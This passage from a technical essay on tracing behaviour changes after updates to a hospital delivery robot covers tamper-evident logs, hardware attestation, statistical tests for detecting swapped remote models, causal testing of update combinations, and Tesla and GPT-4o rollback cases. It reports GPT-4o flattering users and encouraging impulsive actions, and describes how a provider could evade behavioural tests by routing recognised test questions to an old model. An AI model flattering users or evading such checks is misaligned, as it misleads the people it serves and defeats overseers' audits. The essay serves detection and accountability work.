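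They disclose that they built AEROS, the research system they use as their example, and ask readers to weigh it accordingly. The monitor that stopped every attempt was built separately from AEROS. They know of no demonstration of such a scheme over one robot's whole service life.

The scheme would record the hospital robot's update but not flag it. The hospital had authorised the robot to carry samples through the corridors, and the update did not change that authority. Qin and colleagues require a signature for a new model supplier, but in their scheme an update that stays within the contract does not change the digest. New weights from the same supplier would therefore add a log entry at 02:04 without changing the digest. Anyone comparing yesterday's digest with today's would correctly conclude that this was still the authorised robot, but would not learn that it now passed people at 0.4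 m. An unchanged R79SWIN has the same limitation.

If the contract had prohibited passing within 1 m of anyone, a monitor able to measure distance would have had to block the close passes, as a safety controller does. Lowering the limit would then have required the operator's signature, so there would be a record of who allowed it. If the contract had capped the speed, the technician's speed setting would have needed a signature too. But somebody has to think of these limits beforehand, and a strict 1 m rule could leave the robot stuck behind the first row of parked beds. Qin and colleagues recognise that a contract can be too tight or too loose, and that people who have to sign too often will come to treat signing as a ritual. They suggest a lighter signature for routine changes within limits approved in advance.

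### China's register of humanoid robots

In May 2026 a standards committee under China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology launched a platform that assigns each humanoid robot a 29-character code identifying the physical machine. According to Xinhua's *China rolls out "digital ID" system to regulate booming humanoid robot sector* (2026), companies had already issued codes to more than 28,000 robots of 200 models. Xinhua describes a strict rule of "no code, no market access", but Guangming Daily's *Humanoid Robots Are Getting ID Codes* (2026) reports that only group standards, which are voluntary in China, exist so far and that mandatory national standards are still being prepared.

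A humanoid robot's identity code has two characters for the country, four for the company, six for the product model and 17 for the individual robot, according to Beijing Daily's *China's First Full-Lifecycle Management Service Platform for Humanoid Robots Launched in Beijing* (2026). It does not record software versions. 周 (2026) reports in *人形机器人拥有“身份证” 行业探索全生命周期管理* that nobody may change the code during the robot's life. A service company that replaces a key part must be authorised, link the robot to its code again and retest it. 周 mentions no such duty for new software, so a humanoid could presumably receive new weights without a retest.

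It is less clear what the platform stores alongside the code. Chen and Liu (2026), writing in *China Daily* about the first codes in Hubei province, list the manufacturer, hardware parameters, "intelligence level" and factory filing records. The Next Web's *China is giving every humanoid robot a 29-character ID code* adds maintenance history and "software training history", but the official accounts do not confirm that the platform holds any software history. Even a training history would not establish which version a robot was running at a given time. The platform would need a dated entry for each software installation, filed under the robot's permanent code, to establish that.

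Codes may soon extend to machines like the hospital robot. In November 2026 the ministry published draft rules that would cover all types of robot, including service robots, according to IT之家's *工信部就机器人“身份证”暂行办法征求意见，全品类机器人“一机一码”* (2026). In December it put forward a plan for a mandatory ethics standard for humanoids. Global Times' *China’s MIIT proposes mandatory ethics standard* (2026) reports that each robot would need a tamper-proof identifier and that all its data would have to be irreversibly erased when it is scrapped. Erasure would protect people the robot had filmed, but it would also destroy any update record stored only on the robot, so the deployer or supplier would need to keep a copy elsewhere.

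## Protecting the records and proving which version was running

The organisations that write the update record may later have reasons to change it. If a close pass injured somebody, the technician's employer would prefer a log without the speed change, and the supplier would prefer one showing that its new weights arrived after the accident. An administrator can easily edit an ordinary log file, but cryptography can make such edits detectable. It can also provide evidence of which software a robot was running, though much less if that software runs on someone else's server.

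### A chain of three entries

The format by Ojewale and colleagues stores the previous entry's hash in each new entry, which makes the log a hash chain. Li (2026), in *Traceable World State*, uses one to protect a robot's record of the objects around it. Leaving out a format number, the hash of entry *n* is

*h*ₙ = *H*(*n*, *h*ₙ₋₁, *u*ₙ),

where *u*ₙ is the content of the entry and *H* is SHA-256, a standard hash function. Three entries from the hospital robot's update record, with invented and shortened hashes, could look like this:

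| Entry | Content | Previous hash | Own hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0412 | 02:04, robot installs new weights | a41b… | e09d… |
| 0413 | 02:31, technician raises top speed from 1.0 to 1.4 m/s | e09d… | 5b7f… |
| 0414 | 06:40, robot restarts and both changes take effect | 5b7f… | c23a… |

Suppose somebody edits entry 0413 to show the top speed staying at 1.0 m/s. The edited entry's hash is 91d4…, which does not match the stored 5b7f…, so the entry fails its check. A more careful forger also replaces the stored hash with 91d4…. Entry 0413 now passes, but entry 0414 still lists 5b7f… as the previous hash, so the link between the two fails. The forger can fix this by putting 91d4… into entry 0414 and recomputing that entry's hash, which changes from c23a… to 0e66…. Every check inside the log then succeeds. Only someone who noted c23a… beforehand, somewhere the forger cannot reach, can tell that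 the log has changed.

Li tested such a chain on records from 103 simulated runs of the Unitree G1 humanoid. The checks caught all 412 corruptions Li introduced, and the chain added 1.72% to the size of the log. Li acknowledges that the chain alone cannot reveal a complete rewrite of the log. Such a rewrite could be quick, since Li's program verified 500 entries in 0.14 seconds. Adding 500 entries one at a time took 52 seconds, because the program rechecks the whole log before each addition. A robot that logs ten decisions a second produces 500 entries in 50 seconds, so the program would already be falling behind. Li suggests adding entries in batches or checking only from a saved point.

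### One entry out of a million

A plain hash chain is awkward if an investigator needs only one entry. To confirm that entry 0413 belongs to a chain whose final hash she knows, she also has to recompute the hash of every later entry. With a million entries at Li's average of 634 bytes, that means processing about 630 MB of records, most of which the hospital may not want to disclose.

A Merkle tree solves this by hashing the entries in pairs, then hashing the results in pairs, until a single hash remains, the root. For four entries with hashes *h*₁ to *h*₄,

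*h*₁₂ = *H*(*h*₁, *h*₂), *h*₃₄ = *H*(*h*₃, *h*₄), root = *H*(*h*₁₂, *h*₃₄).

To prove that the third entry belongs to the tree, the owner of the log hands over that entry, *h*₄ and *h*₁₂. The investigator computes *h*₃ from the entry, combines it with *h*₄, combines the result with *h*₁₂, and compares the outcome with the root she already has. Each extra level doubles the number of entries but adds only one hash to the proof. A proof for a million entries therefore needs about 20 hashes (2²⁰ = 1,048,576), or 640 bytes at 32 bytes per hash.

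Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026), in *Agent Flight Recorder*, combine the two structures in a log for AI agents that operate software. A chain fixes the order of events, and a Merkle tree covers each batch. They also encrypt each event under its own key, so an operator can show an auditor three disputed events out of 1,000 without revealing the rest. This works only while the operator cooperates, because anyone who obtains the key for a whole batch, for example through a court order, can read everything in it.

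### Hashes in someone else's hands

Since the owner of a log can rewrite all of it, someone else has to receive a copy or the latest root soon after the events. A full copy gives stronger protection because it can restore what the owner deletes, but a copy of a hospital robot's log may also contain images of patients. A root does not disclose the entries. It can reveal a deletion but cannot restore what was deleted. The hospital and the supplier could easily exchange roots every hour. But if the last exchange was at 02:00 and an intruder takes over the robot's computer at 02:50, the intruder can still rewrite the records of the 02:04 installation and the 02:31 speed change, and the log will pass every check.

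A supplier that sends roots privately could also keep two versions of its log, giving the hospital the root of one and a regulator the root of the other. Neither would notice until they compared roots. A public append-only log, which anyone can read and from which nobody can remove an entry unnoticed, makes that comparison easy. A proof about as short as the one for a single entry can show that today's log still contains all of yesterday's. *Lightweight Tamper-Evident Log Integrity Verification for IoT Edge Environments* (2026) traces the technique from digital time-stamping in 1991 to Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs that lets website owners look for certificates wrongly issued in their name.

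Bindschaedler and colleagues publish their roots on a blockchain, a public log that many independent computers maintain together. In tests on artificial workloads, their system detected every edited, deleted, reordered or duplicated history and raised no false alarms. It added 48 microseconds and 512 bytes per event, and publishing a root every 100 events cost $2.30 per 100,000 events. At that rate, publishing would cost about $10 a day for a robot that logs ten events a second for twelve hours a day. Publishing a root every hour would cost a few cents a day but leave more time for tampering. The researchers recommend a public blockchain only where the parties have not agreed on a neutral keeper in advance. A hospital and its supplier could instead name a time-stamping service in their existing contract.

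### A protected log in a simulated hospital

*Enhancing Trust in Autonomous Agents* (Fernández-Becerra, González-Sanatamarta and colleagues, 2024) presents a protected log for robots that run ROS. It stores the data needed to reconstruct a journey, including the map, laser scans, camera images, estimated positions and speed commands. The software links the hashes of selected messages into a chain, signs them in groups and sends them to a program on the Ethereum blockchain. Only the program's owner can add hashes, but anyone can check whether and when a particular hash was added.

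They tested the log on a simulated RB-1, a mobile robot from the company Robotnik, in a simulated hospital with a simulated blockchain. Three routes, six recording methods and six repetitions made 108 runs. The main cost was that the recorder missed some messages:

| Share of messages hashed | Messages lost, compared with recording without protection |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | Under 5%, even for data sent over 300 times a second |
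| 1 in 50, or a share adapted to each type of message | Under 10% |
| 1 in 10 | Up to more than 30% for data sent about 100 times a second or more |

The other effects on performance were small. Processor use stayed at around 30% with every method, memory use differed by no more than 0.5 GB, and disk writing by no more than 0.40 MB a second. Network traffic stayed below 0.20 MB a second. Fernández-Becerra and colleagues do not report the delay per entry, and because the blockchain was simulated, their tests could not measure how long a real one would take to accept a hash.

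Hashing only one message in 100 preserves the recorder's performance but leaves the other 99 open to editing. The simulated robot sent laser scans, which measure the distance to obstacles, about 47 times a second, so the software hashed roughly one scan every two seconds. If the robot passed 0.4 m from an obstacle between two hashed scans, somebody could edit the scans of that pass and every check would still succeed. Hashing every message and publishing one Merkle root per batch would make such edits detectable. But the robot's computer would then have to hash all the camera images, about 27 MB a second, and large images already slowed the recorder.

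The same system lets a language model answer questions from the log, but protecting the log doesn't make those answers reliable. Although GPT-4 graded at least 75% of the answers as correct in each of the three scenarios, the model had trouble with questions such as where the robot had started.

### Attestation, from start-up to signed report

An entry recording that the robot restarted with new weights at 06:40 comes from the robot's own software, which may be faulty or compromised. Attestation provides separate evidence, usually from a security chip:

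1. When the robot starts, a small program that nobody can alter runs first. It computes the hash of the next program and sends it to the chip before starting that program.
2. The chip combines this hash, *m*, with the value already in a register, *r*, so that *r*_new = *H*(*r*_old, *m*). Software can add to the register but cannot set it to a chosen value, and only a restart clears it.
3. Each program measures the next one in the same way, from the start-up loader through the operating system to the control software. If the developers have provided for it, the control software also measures the file of weights.
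4. Later, a verifier such as the hospital sends the robot a random number that it has not used before.
5. The chip signs the register's value together with this number, using a private key that never leaves the chip.
6. The verifier checks the signature, and checks the number to rule out an old report. It then recomputes the register's value from the robot's list of hashes and compares that list with the hashes the supplier has published.

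The register works like a hash chain inside the chip. If the hospital received a valid report at 07:00 and the list contained the hash of the new weights, that would be strong evidence that the robot loaded them at its last start. A report from 06:15 would still contain the old hash, because the robot did not restart until 06:40. Neither report would cover the technician's speed setting unless the start-up software also measured the settings file. Nor would either report show whether an intruder altered the software in memory after it had started, or whether the supplier's genuine file was safe.

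The robot's report is of little help when the policy runs on someone else's server. The chip measures the robot's own software, which may do little more than send images to an address and carry out the reply. If the provider replaced the model at that address, the report would stay the same. The server would need its own chip, and the provider would have to tie that chip's report to the answers the robot received. Otherwise the provider could attest one machine and send answers from another. Many providers keep their weights secret, so the hospital would probably not know which hash to expect, but it could still detect an update by comparing today's hash with yesterday's.

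### Recognising a remote model by its answers

Without a report from the server, the hospital can only examine the model's answers. Different answers don't prove that the model is different, because language models choose their words partly by chance, and identical weights can give slightly different results on different hardware. *Model Equality Testing* (2024) compares a sample of answers from the service with a sample from a trusted copy, and tests statistically whether both could have come from the same model.

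*One Token Is Enough* (2026) uses answers only one token long, which is a word or part of one. This works because language models asked for a random number pick some numbers more often than others. In an invented example, the hospital asks a remote model 1,000 times a day for a random number from 1 to 10. It answered 7 620 times yesterday and 540 times today. If the model and its settings were the same, chance would produce a gap this large only about three times in 10,000. The question works well because it has no right answer that all good models would give.

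Such tests have found discrepancies. *One Token Is Enough* reports that Gao and colleagues audited services that offer Llama, a model with publicly available weights, and found that a third of them deviated from those weights. The cause may be fairly mundane, such as storing the weights with fewer digits to save memory. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) used the same kind of test on unofficial resellers and found that one reseller's "GPT-5" answered differently from the official model on two sets of questions. The paper also warns that passing the test does not prove that a reseller is serving the right model, because the result covers only the questions asked.

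Newer methods are designed to avoid false alarms and reveal more about the substituted model. *API-TAIL* (2026) allows for the different settings honest providers use to run the same model. It stayed within its false-alarm limit for all 26 ordinary honest services it tested, and needed only a few hundred requests to detect a provider that answered 10% of them with another model. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (2026) compares a suspect service with a trusted one, question by question, then estimates which model has replaced the advertised one and how often.

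All these comparisons need a reference, which for an overnight update is yesterday's model. The provider may already have withdrawn it, so daily test questions have to start before anybody suspects a change. An unannounced replacement can also spoil an experiment in progress. *From Benchmarks to Behaviors* (Hagar, 2026), a framework for testing AI agents, offers the option of running the conditions in random order, so that a replacement halfway through is less likely to look like an effect of one condition.

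### Two models, 24 identical answers

The battery that could not distinguish two providers' models comes from *Governed Individuation* (Qin, Luan and colleagues, 2026). Its 24 multiple-choice questions cover spatial relations, possible uses of objects, task planning, refusals, and permitted actions that resemble forbidden ones. GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash each took it three times in July 2026. Both chose the sound option on every question each time, and adding an instruction that stressed efficiency changed no answers.

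This battery therefore could not detect a provider replacing one of these models with the other. Identical answers to a fixed set of questions are weak evidence that the model is the same, because competent models give the same answer wherever one is clearly right. Qin and colleagues conclude that such a test can certify equivalent behaviour on the questions asked but cannot establish which model answered them.

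The two models might still behave differently in a corridor, since none of the questions measured how closely a robot passes people. Their answers to other questions might also distinguish them. The sound option was always A, which made scoring simple but meant that a program that printed "A" 24 times would have matched both models. Qin and colleagues acknowledge that two models can match on this battery merely by being correct, but argue that on questions that do separate competent models, a different answer no longer implies a danger. That objection is fair if the aim is to detect dangerous behaviour, but a harmless difference, such as a new favourite number, works just as well for someone who only wants to know whether the model has changed.

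A provider that recognises the test questions is harder to deal with, because it could send those questions to the old model and the robot's ordinary requests to the new one. Qin and colleagues list providers that learn the questions as an open problem for behavioural tests, and think the solution will need cryptography or hardware. Meanwhile, the hospital could make this evasion more difficult, though not impossible, by varying its questions and mixing them in with the robot's normal traffic.

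### Unaltered records that are not true

Hashes and signatures can establish that nobody has changed a record since it was sealed, but not that the record was true at the time. If a shifted camera mount puts a wrong distance in the log, the hash chain will preserve the error. If a technician logs in with a colleague's password, the entry will have the wrong name even though nobody has altered it. Bindschaedler and colleagues state that once an intruder fully controls the machine, their system can protect only the earlier entries and cannot guarantee that new ones are true.

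Entries can also go missing before they are sealed. Bindschaedler and colleagues explicitly do not promise completeness, because an event that never reaches the recorder leaves no gap in the chain. The loss need not be deliberate, and a chain would still pass every check after the kind of message loss that Fernández-Becerra and colleagues measured. Numbering events at their source helps, because a missing number then reveals a missing event. A second organisation's record helps more. If the supplier's server recorded sending the weights at 02:03 but the robot's log shows no installation, an investigator knows that something is missing and roughly when it happened.

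A hash chain fixes the order of entries within one log, but not across logs on different machines, whose clocks disagree. If the data recorder's clock runs three minutes behind the clock used for the update record, a close pass that happened at 06:41, after the restart, is logged at 06:38, which wrongly places it before the restart, when the old weights were in use. The robot's software can reduce this problem by regularly copying the latest hash from each log into the other. An entry that contains a hash must be later than the entry the hash came from, whatever the clocks show. Every entry beneath a published root must also have existed before the root was published.

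A signature proves which key somebody used, but not who used it. A thief with the supplier's key can sign false entries in the supplier's name until others learn of the theft. The key's rightful holder may also be the party under investigation. In the design by Fernández-Becerra and colleagues, only the owner of the blockchain program can add hashes, and in a hospital that could well be the supplier or the hospital itself. Hashes held elsewhere would stop the owner from changing its records later, but not from writing false ones in the first place. If an installation entry needed signatures from both the supplier and the hospital, the two would have to collude to invent one.

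## Testing whether the update caused the change

A complete and unaltered record would show that the new weights and the higher speed setting took effect before the hospital robot's first close pass, but not that either change caused the close passes. To establish the cause, an investigator has to find out how the robot would have moved without those changes.

The philosopher David Lewis defined causation in terms of causal dependence (*Counterfactual Theories of Causation*, Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2001). In his account, an event *e* causally depends on an event *c* if both happened and *e* would not have happened without *c*, which lawyers know as the but-for test.

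"It began after the update" gives only the order of the two events. Suppose the hospital opened a new ward that week, and because of this it both ordered the update and parked spare beds in the corridor. If the beds forced the robot closer to people, the close passes would follow the update without depending on it. Lewis kept the past as it was until just before the supposed cause, which rules out arguing that without the update there would have been no new ward, and so no beds and no close passes. The test is whether the previous software would have kept 1 m from people with the ward open and the beds in place.

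Lewis also allowed for causes that only change the odds. If somebody turns up a dial that makes a bomb much more likely to explode, and the bomb explodes, turning the dial caused the explosion, even though the bomb might have gone off at the lower setting. This version suits a policy whose movements are partly random. The update caused a close pass if that pass would have been much less likely without the update.

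### When either change is enough, and when it takes both

The but-for test becomes unreliable when several changes coincide. Let *W* = 1 if the robot has the new weights, *S* = 1 if it has the new speed setting, and *C* = 1 if it passes close. If either change alone is enough to cause a close pass, then *C* = max(*W*, *S*). If both changes are needed, then *C* = min(*W*, *S*).

| Weights | Speed setting | Distance if either is enough | Distance if it takes both |
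|---|---|---|---|
| Old | Old | 1 m | 1 m |
| New | Old | 0.4 m | 1 m |
| Old | New | 0.4 m | 1 m |
| New | New | 0.4 m | 0.4 m |

Halpern (2015) analyses the same two patterns in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, using a forest that burns down after a lightning strike and an arsonist's match. In his definition, *X* is a cause of an outcome if both happened, and if a different *X* would have prevented the outcome while some set of other facts stayed as they actually were. *X* must also include nothing unnecessary. If both changes were needed, the new weights and the speed setting are each a cause, because undoing either one restores the metre. If either change alone was enough, the two together are the cause, and each is only part of it.

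*Responsibility* can also be expressed as a number. *Tracing Actual Causes with Counterfactual Witness Maps* (2026) applies a formula from Halpern's later work to the forest fire example. The formula divides 1 by the sum of the number of changes in the cause and the number of other facts that have to be held in place. When either fire alone is enough to burn the forest, the lightning and the arsonist each get 1/2. When both are needed, each gets 1, so the scores need not add up to 1. The scores measure how an outcome depends on its causes, and a court may divide liability quite differently.

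A third pattern arises when one cause acts before another that would have had the same effect. Suppose that at 7:14 a remote operator took over and steered the robot past the nurse at 0.4 m, and that the policy with the new weights would have done the same. The robot would have passed close even without the operator, so the operator fails the but-for test despite having steered. Halpern's definition solves this by holding fixed the fact that the policy's commands did not reach the motors. With that fixed, the close pass would not have happened without the operator, so the operator counts as a cause. An investigator can reason like this only if the data recorder logged whether the operator or the policy was in control.

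### Before-and-after comparison and rollback

A before-and-after comparison is the easiest test, because the data recorder already has the numbers, but it is also the weakest. If 2 of 500 encounters were close on the day before the update and 55 of 500 on the day after, chance is not a plausible explanation. But anything else that changed overnight, including the beds, could explain the difference just as well.

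If robots that have not yet received the new version use the same corridors and still keep 1 m, the beds are an unlikely cause. Ideally, the supplier would choose the first robots for a staged release at random, because robots picked for their quiet wards would differ from the rest in their surroundings as well as their software.

A rollback is stronger evidence because the investigator decides when it happens. If the distance returns to 1 m, any other cause would have to have coincided with a software change twice, and if it falls again after she reinstalls the update, three times. She should reinstall it in a closed corridor because she suspects that version is dangerous.

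A rollback may undo more or less than intended. It usually involves a restart, which can clear an unrelated fault. It may also leave behind maps and notes that the robot wrote under the new version, so the old weights may not behave as they did before. If two changes were made together, undoing only one can mislead. When either change is enough to cause the behaviour, undoing one has no effect. When the behaviour requires both, undoing one stops it and makes that change look like the sole cause.

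### Why a log cannot simply be replayed

A better comparison is to run the old and new versions in the same situations, so that traffic, floors and lighting cannot explain a difference. The investigator can use recorded data for this, feeding the images and instruction from 7:14 to both versions and comparing the movements they output. This works well for a single step and quickly finds situations in which the outputs differ.

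Once the new version chooses a different movement from the one in the log, the replay tests it on images that its own movements would never have produced. Suppose the log comes from the old version, which began to swing left two seconds before it met the nurse, while the new version would have gone straight on. The next recorded image shows the corridor from the old version's position. The new version would have been somewhere else, and the nurse might have stepped back on seeing it.

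Yao, Parbhoo and colleagues (2022), in *Policy Optimization with Sparse Global Contrastive Explanations*, define a diverging state as a situation in which two policies probably act differently and end up in different situations as a result. They use a fitness app to illustrate the limits of past data, since nobody can tell from a user's old workouts how much fat a new routine will burn until somebody tries it. In such cases they estimate the new policy's results from the old data, a method called off-policy evaluation, and report how uncertain the estimate is.

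One common form of off-policy evaluation gives each recorded run a weight,

*w* = Π π_new(*a*ₜ | *o*ₜ) / π_old(*a*ₜ | *o*ₜ),

where the product covers all steps *t*, and each factor divides the new policy's probability of the recorded action *a*ₜ, given the observation *o*ₜ, by the old policy's. Runs that the new policy would have been more likely to produce count for more. These weights get out of hand quickly. If every factor is 1.2, a run of 50 steps gets a weight of about 9,100, so a few runs can determine the whole estimate. And if the old version never passed anyone at 0.4 m, the log contains no close pass to give a weight to.

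A simulator avoids this problem by computing new images for wherever the robot goes. It also lets the investigator give both versions the same nurse, the same beds and the same starting point, and run them thousands of times without endangering a patient.

Simulation can mislead, however. A simulated nurse may walk straight on where a real one would step aside, which would change the distance between her and the robot. Artificial images may cause more errors in one version than in the other, so the simulator's errors may not cancel out when the two are compared. If the simulator leaves out the delay between sensing and moving, it will also understate the effect of the speed setting, because a robot at 1.4 m/s travels 40% farther during each delay than one at 1.0 m/s.

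As a sensible precaution, the investigator can simulate the robot exactly as it was yesterday and as it is today. If the simulated rates of close passes don't resemble those in the log, the simulation is missing something important. The investigator can then repeat the most important comparisons with a real robot in a closed corridor.

### Every combination of the changes

Testing every way three changes might combine requires running all eight combinations. In an invented trial, the investigator runs each combination 100 times, using the same 100 situations. Many of these situations are in crowded corridors, where even the old version occasionally comes within 0.5 m of someone. She counts this as a close pass.

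| Weights | Top speed | Close passes without "hurry" | With "hurry" | Total in 200 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old | 1.0 m/s | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| New | 1.0 m/s | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Old | 1.4 m/s | 3 | 2 | 5 |
| New | 1.4 m/s | 11 | 11 | 22 |

Both changes together raised the rate from 1.5% to 11%, a difference of 9.5 percentage points. The standard error of this difference is

√(0.11 × 0.89/200 + 0.015 × 0.985/200) ≈ 0.024,

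and 1.96 standard errors either side give a 95% interval of about 5 to 14 points. The formula is rough for a count as low as 3, but an exact test also puts the probability of so large a gap by chance below 1 in 1,000. For the new weights alone, the interval runs from −2 to 3 points, and for the speed setting alone from −2 to 4, so neither has a demonstrable effect by itself.

To check whether the changes reinforce each other, the investigator compares the 22 close passes seen with both changes to the number expected if their separate effects simply added. The weights alone added 1 close pass to the baseline of 3, and the speed setting alone added 2, so both together should have produced about 6. The surplus of 16 in 200 runs is 8 percentage points, with an interval of 2.5 to 13.5, so the combination had an effect beyond the sum of the separate ones. Because the other counts are only 3, 4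 and 5, she cannot rule out that each change has a modest effect of its own, which the other multiplies.

The robot made 17 close passes in 400 runs with the nurse's instruction and 17 in 400 runs without it, so the instruction made no measurable difference. The interval for the difference is about 3 percentage points in either direction, so a small effect remains possible.

The new weights and the speed setting together caused the increase in close passes, and undoing either one would remove most of it. But each side could honestly reach a different conclusion from a sound experiment that uses only half the table. The supplier could add the new weights to yesterday's robot, see close passes rise from 3 to 4, and report that the weights are harmless. The hospital could remove them from today's robot, see close passes fall from 22 to 5, and report that the weights are to blame.

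For a single event, such as the pass at 7:14, the tests can give a probability that the changes caused it. Taken at face value, the counts imply that at most 3 in 22 close passes would have happened without the changes, so the probability that this one depended on them is at least 86%. This assumes that the corridor at 7:14 resembled the test situations.

Eight combinations are manageable, but 20 changes would give more than a million. Zeller (1999), in *Yesterday, my program worked. Today, it does not. Why?*, presents a faster search. It applies half of the changes to the old version, then the other half. If one half fails, the search continues there. If both halves work, the fault must need changes from each, so the method searches one half while keeping the other applied. Zeller illustrates this with eight changes, of which numbers 3 and 6 cause a failure only together:

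| Test | Changes applied | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 to 4 | Works |
| 2 | 5 to 8 | Works |
| 3 | 1, 2 and 5 to 8 | Works |
| 4 | 3 to 8 | Fails |
| 5 | 3 and 5 to 8 | Fails, so 3 is necessary |
| 6 | 1 to 6 | Fails |
| 7 | 1 to 5 | Works, so 6 is necessary |

The method takes seven tests instead of 256. Zeller also used it on a new release of the debugging program GDB, in which 178,000 lines had changed, and found the single change that caused the failure within a few hours. If two changes are each enough to cause the failure, the search finds only one of them, so the investigator has to undo that one and search again.

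Robots make this harder in two ways. First, some combinations may not run at all, for example if the new weights need an image format that only the new camera software supplies. Zeller's extended method deals with such cases by trying smaller groups of changes. Second, his tests either work or fail, whereas the hospital robot passes close in at most 11% of runs, so each line of the table would take hundreds of runs.

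### Rare behaviour

Two hundred runs are enough to find a behaviour that occurs in 11% of encounters, but not one that occurs in 1 of 1,000. The probability of seeing such a behaviour at least once in *n* runs is 1 − 0.999ⁿ. For this to reach 95%,

*n* ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.999 ≈ 2,995,

or about 3,000 runs. With 200 runs the probability is only 18%. A robot with 500 encounters a day would show the behaviour every other day on average, so a hospital could easily discover within a week what the supplier's tests had missed.

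Seeing the behaviour once does not show that the update made it more common. If the rate doubled from 1 to 2 in 1,000, an investigator would need about 23,500 runs of each version for an 80% chance of detecting the increase. At 30 seconds a run, that is more than eight days of continuous testing per version. That many runs would be possible in a simulator but not for staff testing in a closed corridor. Staff could instead concentrate on narrow passages and blind corners, where close passes are more frequent, although the rates they measured would not match those of an ordinary day.

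### Different outputs from the same input

Repeated runs can differ even if nobody has changed anything. Fixing the random seed makes the software repeat its random choices, but other sources of variation remain.

One is rounding. A computer that kept only three significant digits would work out (1,000 + 4) + 4 as 1,000, because each 4 is rounded away, but 1,000 + (4 + 4) as 1,010. Real computers keep more digits but have the same problem, so the order in which they add numbers can affect the result. Willison (2025) describes a popular explanation for why language models give varying answers even with a fixed seed, which is that a graphics chip does many calculations at once and their order depends on which finishes first.

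In September 2025, Horace He and colleagues at the AI company Thinking Machines Lab concluded, in a passage Sarmah quotes, that answers vary mainly because the load on the server varies, rather than because of this timing. Berkowitz summarises their finding that most of the calculations give the same result each time as long as the amount of data stays the same. But a server handles several customers' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch affects the order of the additions. A hospital robot that calls a remote model could therefore get a different answer because other customers are sending more requests.

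He and colleagues published code that keeps the order the same for any batch size. According to Willison, it made the small language model Qwen3-8B fully repeatable. Morph's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2026), a page from a company that sells code-editing models, reports 80 different outputs in 1,000 identical runs before such a correction and no differences after it, with about 34% overhead. A supplier might accept this overhead for an investigation but not for everyday service.

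A physical robot's behaviour would vary between runs even if its calculations were repeatable. An image may arrive a few milliseconds late, causing the policy to act on the previous one, and the wheels' grip on the floor varies slightly. Investigators would also still need many runs, because 200 runs with the same seed and the same input would amount to a single observation. Before comparing two versions, an investigator should therefore compare the old version with itself. If two sets of 200 runs with identical software differ by ten close passes, a difference of ten between versions is little evidence that the update changed the robot's behaviour.

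### Judging an update by watching the robot

A supplier is more likely to show hospital staff the old and new versions side by side than a table of 800 runs. *Assessing Policy Updates* (Solomon, Amir and Ben-Porat, 2025) tested whether people can judge an update from such demonstrations. The researchers recruited 308 people online and analysed the results of 280. Each person watched a simulated agent collect coloured balls on a grid while avoiding lava, and corrected moves they disagreed with. A program then chose, from a ready-made set, the policy that best matched the corrections. This happened five times.

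One group learned only that the agent had been updated. The other groups watched both versions on the board they had just corrected, on a random board, or on the board where the two versions' scores differed most, and then chose which version to keep. Solomon and colleagues checked whether each choice was right on average over 18 boards.

When an update had made the agent worse, people who saw the board with the largest difference chose correctly 72.7% of the time. Those who saw the familiar board did so 42.0% of the time, which is worse than chance, even though everyone had been told beforehand that updates can do harm. The familiar board was better for judging the agent on that board alone. When an update had helped there, 89.8% of those who saw the familiar board recognised it, compared with 77.7% of those who saw the board with the largest difference. Satisfaction with the demonstrations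 did not differ significantly between the groups, so satisfaction is a poor guide to whether a demonstration has informed people.

The program needed both versions' scores on the boards to find the board with the largest difference. A supplier that can select a demonstration this way has already measured which version is better, so the method only helps to communicate that result. It also gives whoever selects the demonstration a lot of power, because a supplier could show the one corridor where the new version looks best. Solomon and colleagues acknowledge that a grid with ready-made policies is much simpler than a real setting and that their participants were not experts.

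An earlier experiment suggests that contrast alone does not help. In *(When) Are Contrastive Explanations of Reinforcement Learning Helpful?* (Narayanan, Lage and Doshi-Velez, 2022), participants used a diagram of an agent's rules to predict its next move in a maze. Some diagrams gave all the rules, and others gave only those that differed from a policy the participants had memorised. The complete diagrams generally worked better when they were no larger than the contrasting ones, and no worse when they were larger. Reading rules is a different task from watching two robots, but the result is a reason to show hospital staff everything the new version does, not only how it differs from the old one.

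### False braking after a Tesla update

Tesla released version 2021.36.5.2 of its car software late on Saturday, 23 October 2021, to drivers testing its driver-assistance system. Tesla's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 21V-846* (2021), filed with the US road safety regulator, gives the sequence of events. Reports of false collision warnings and unnecessary emergency braking began the next morning. Within hours, Tesla cancelled the update on cars that had not installed it. On affected cars, it switched off the warnings and automatic braking, restored earlier software, or did both. The Truth About Cars' *Tesla Fixes Full Self-Driving Beta Software Issue* (2021) quotes Elon Musk announcing a temporary return from version 10.3 of the driver-assistance system to 10.2.

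By that evening, Tesla could reproduce the fault at will and had found the cause. When a car came out of a standby mode in which one of its two chips was inactive, the new software broke the communication between the chips. The neural networks that process video then ran less consistently and could calculate a false speed for another vehicle, which set off the brakes. Engineers tested a corrected version overnight and could not reproduce the fault. Tesla began sending it out on Monday morning and decided on a formal recall on Tuesday.

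The timing suggested that the release was responsible, but the reproduction and the overnight test are much better evidence. They amount to running a faulty and a corrected version under the same conditions, with a mechanism that connects the software to the braking. The withdrawal is weaker evidence because, where Tesla had switched off automatic braking, false braking would have stopped whatever its cause.

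The fault also occurred only when a car running the new software woke from standby. A test that always started with a fully awake car would have missed it. Tesla identified 11,728 affected cars from its records of which software they ran, and estimated that all of them had the defect. By 27 October, it had received only 39 reports that were or might be related, about one for every 300 cars. This is Tesla's own account, and the filing does not include the test data.

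### The GPT-4o rollback

OpenAI relied on a different kind of evidence, user feedback and internal signals, when it withdrew an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT. A robot that used GPT-4o for conversation would have changed with the update too. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the rollout began on 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. The new version flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. By Sunday, 27 April, the feedback and signals had convinced OpenAI that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions late that night and began a full rollback on Monday, which took about 24 hours.

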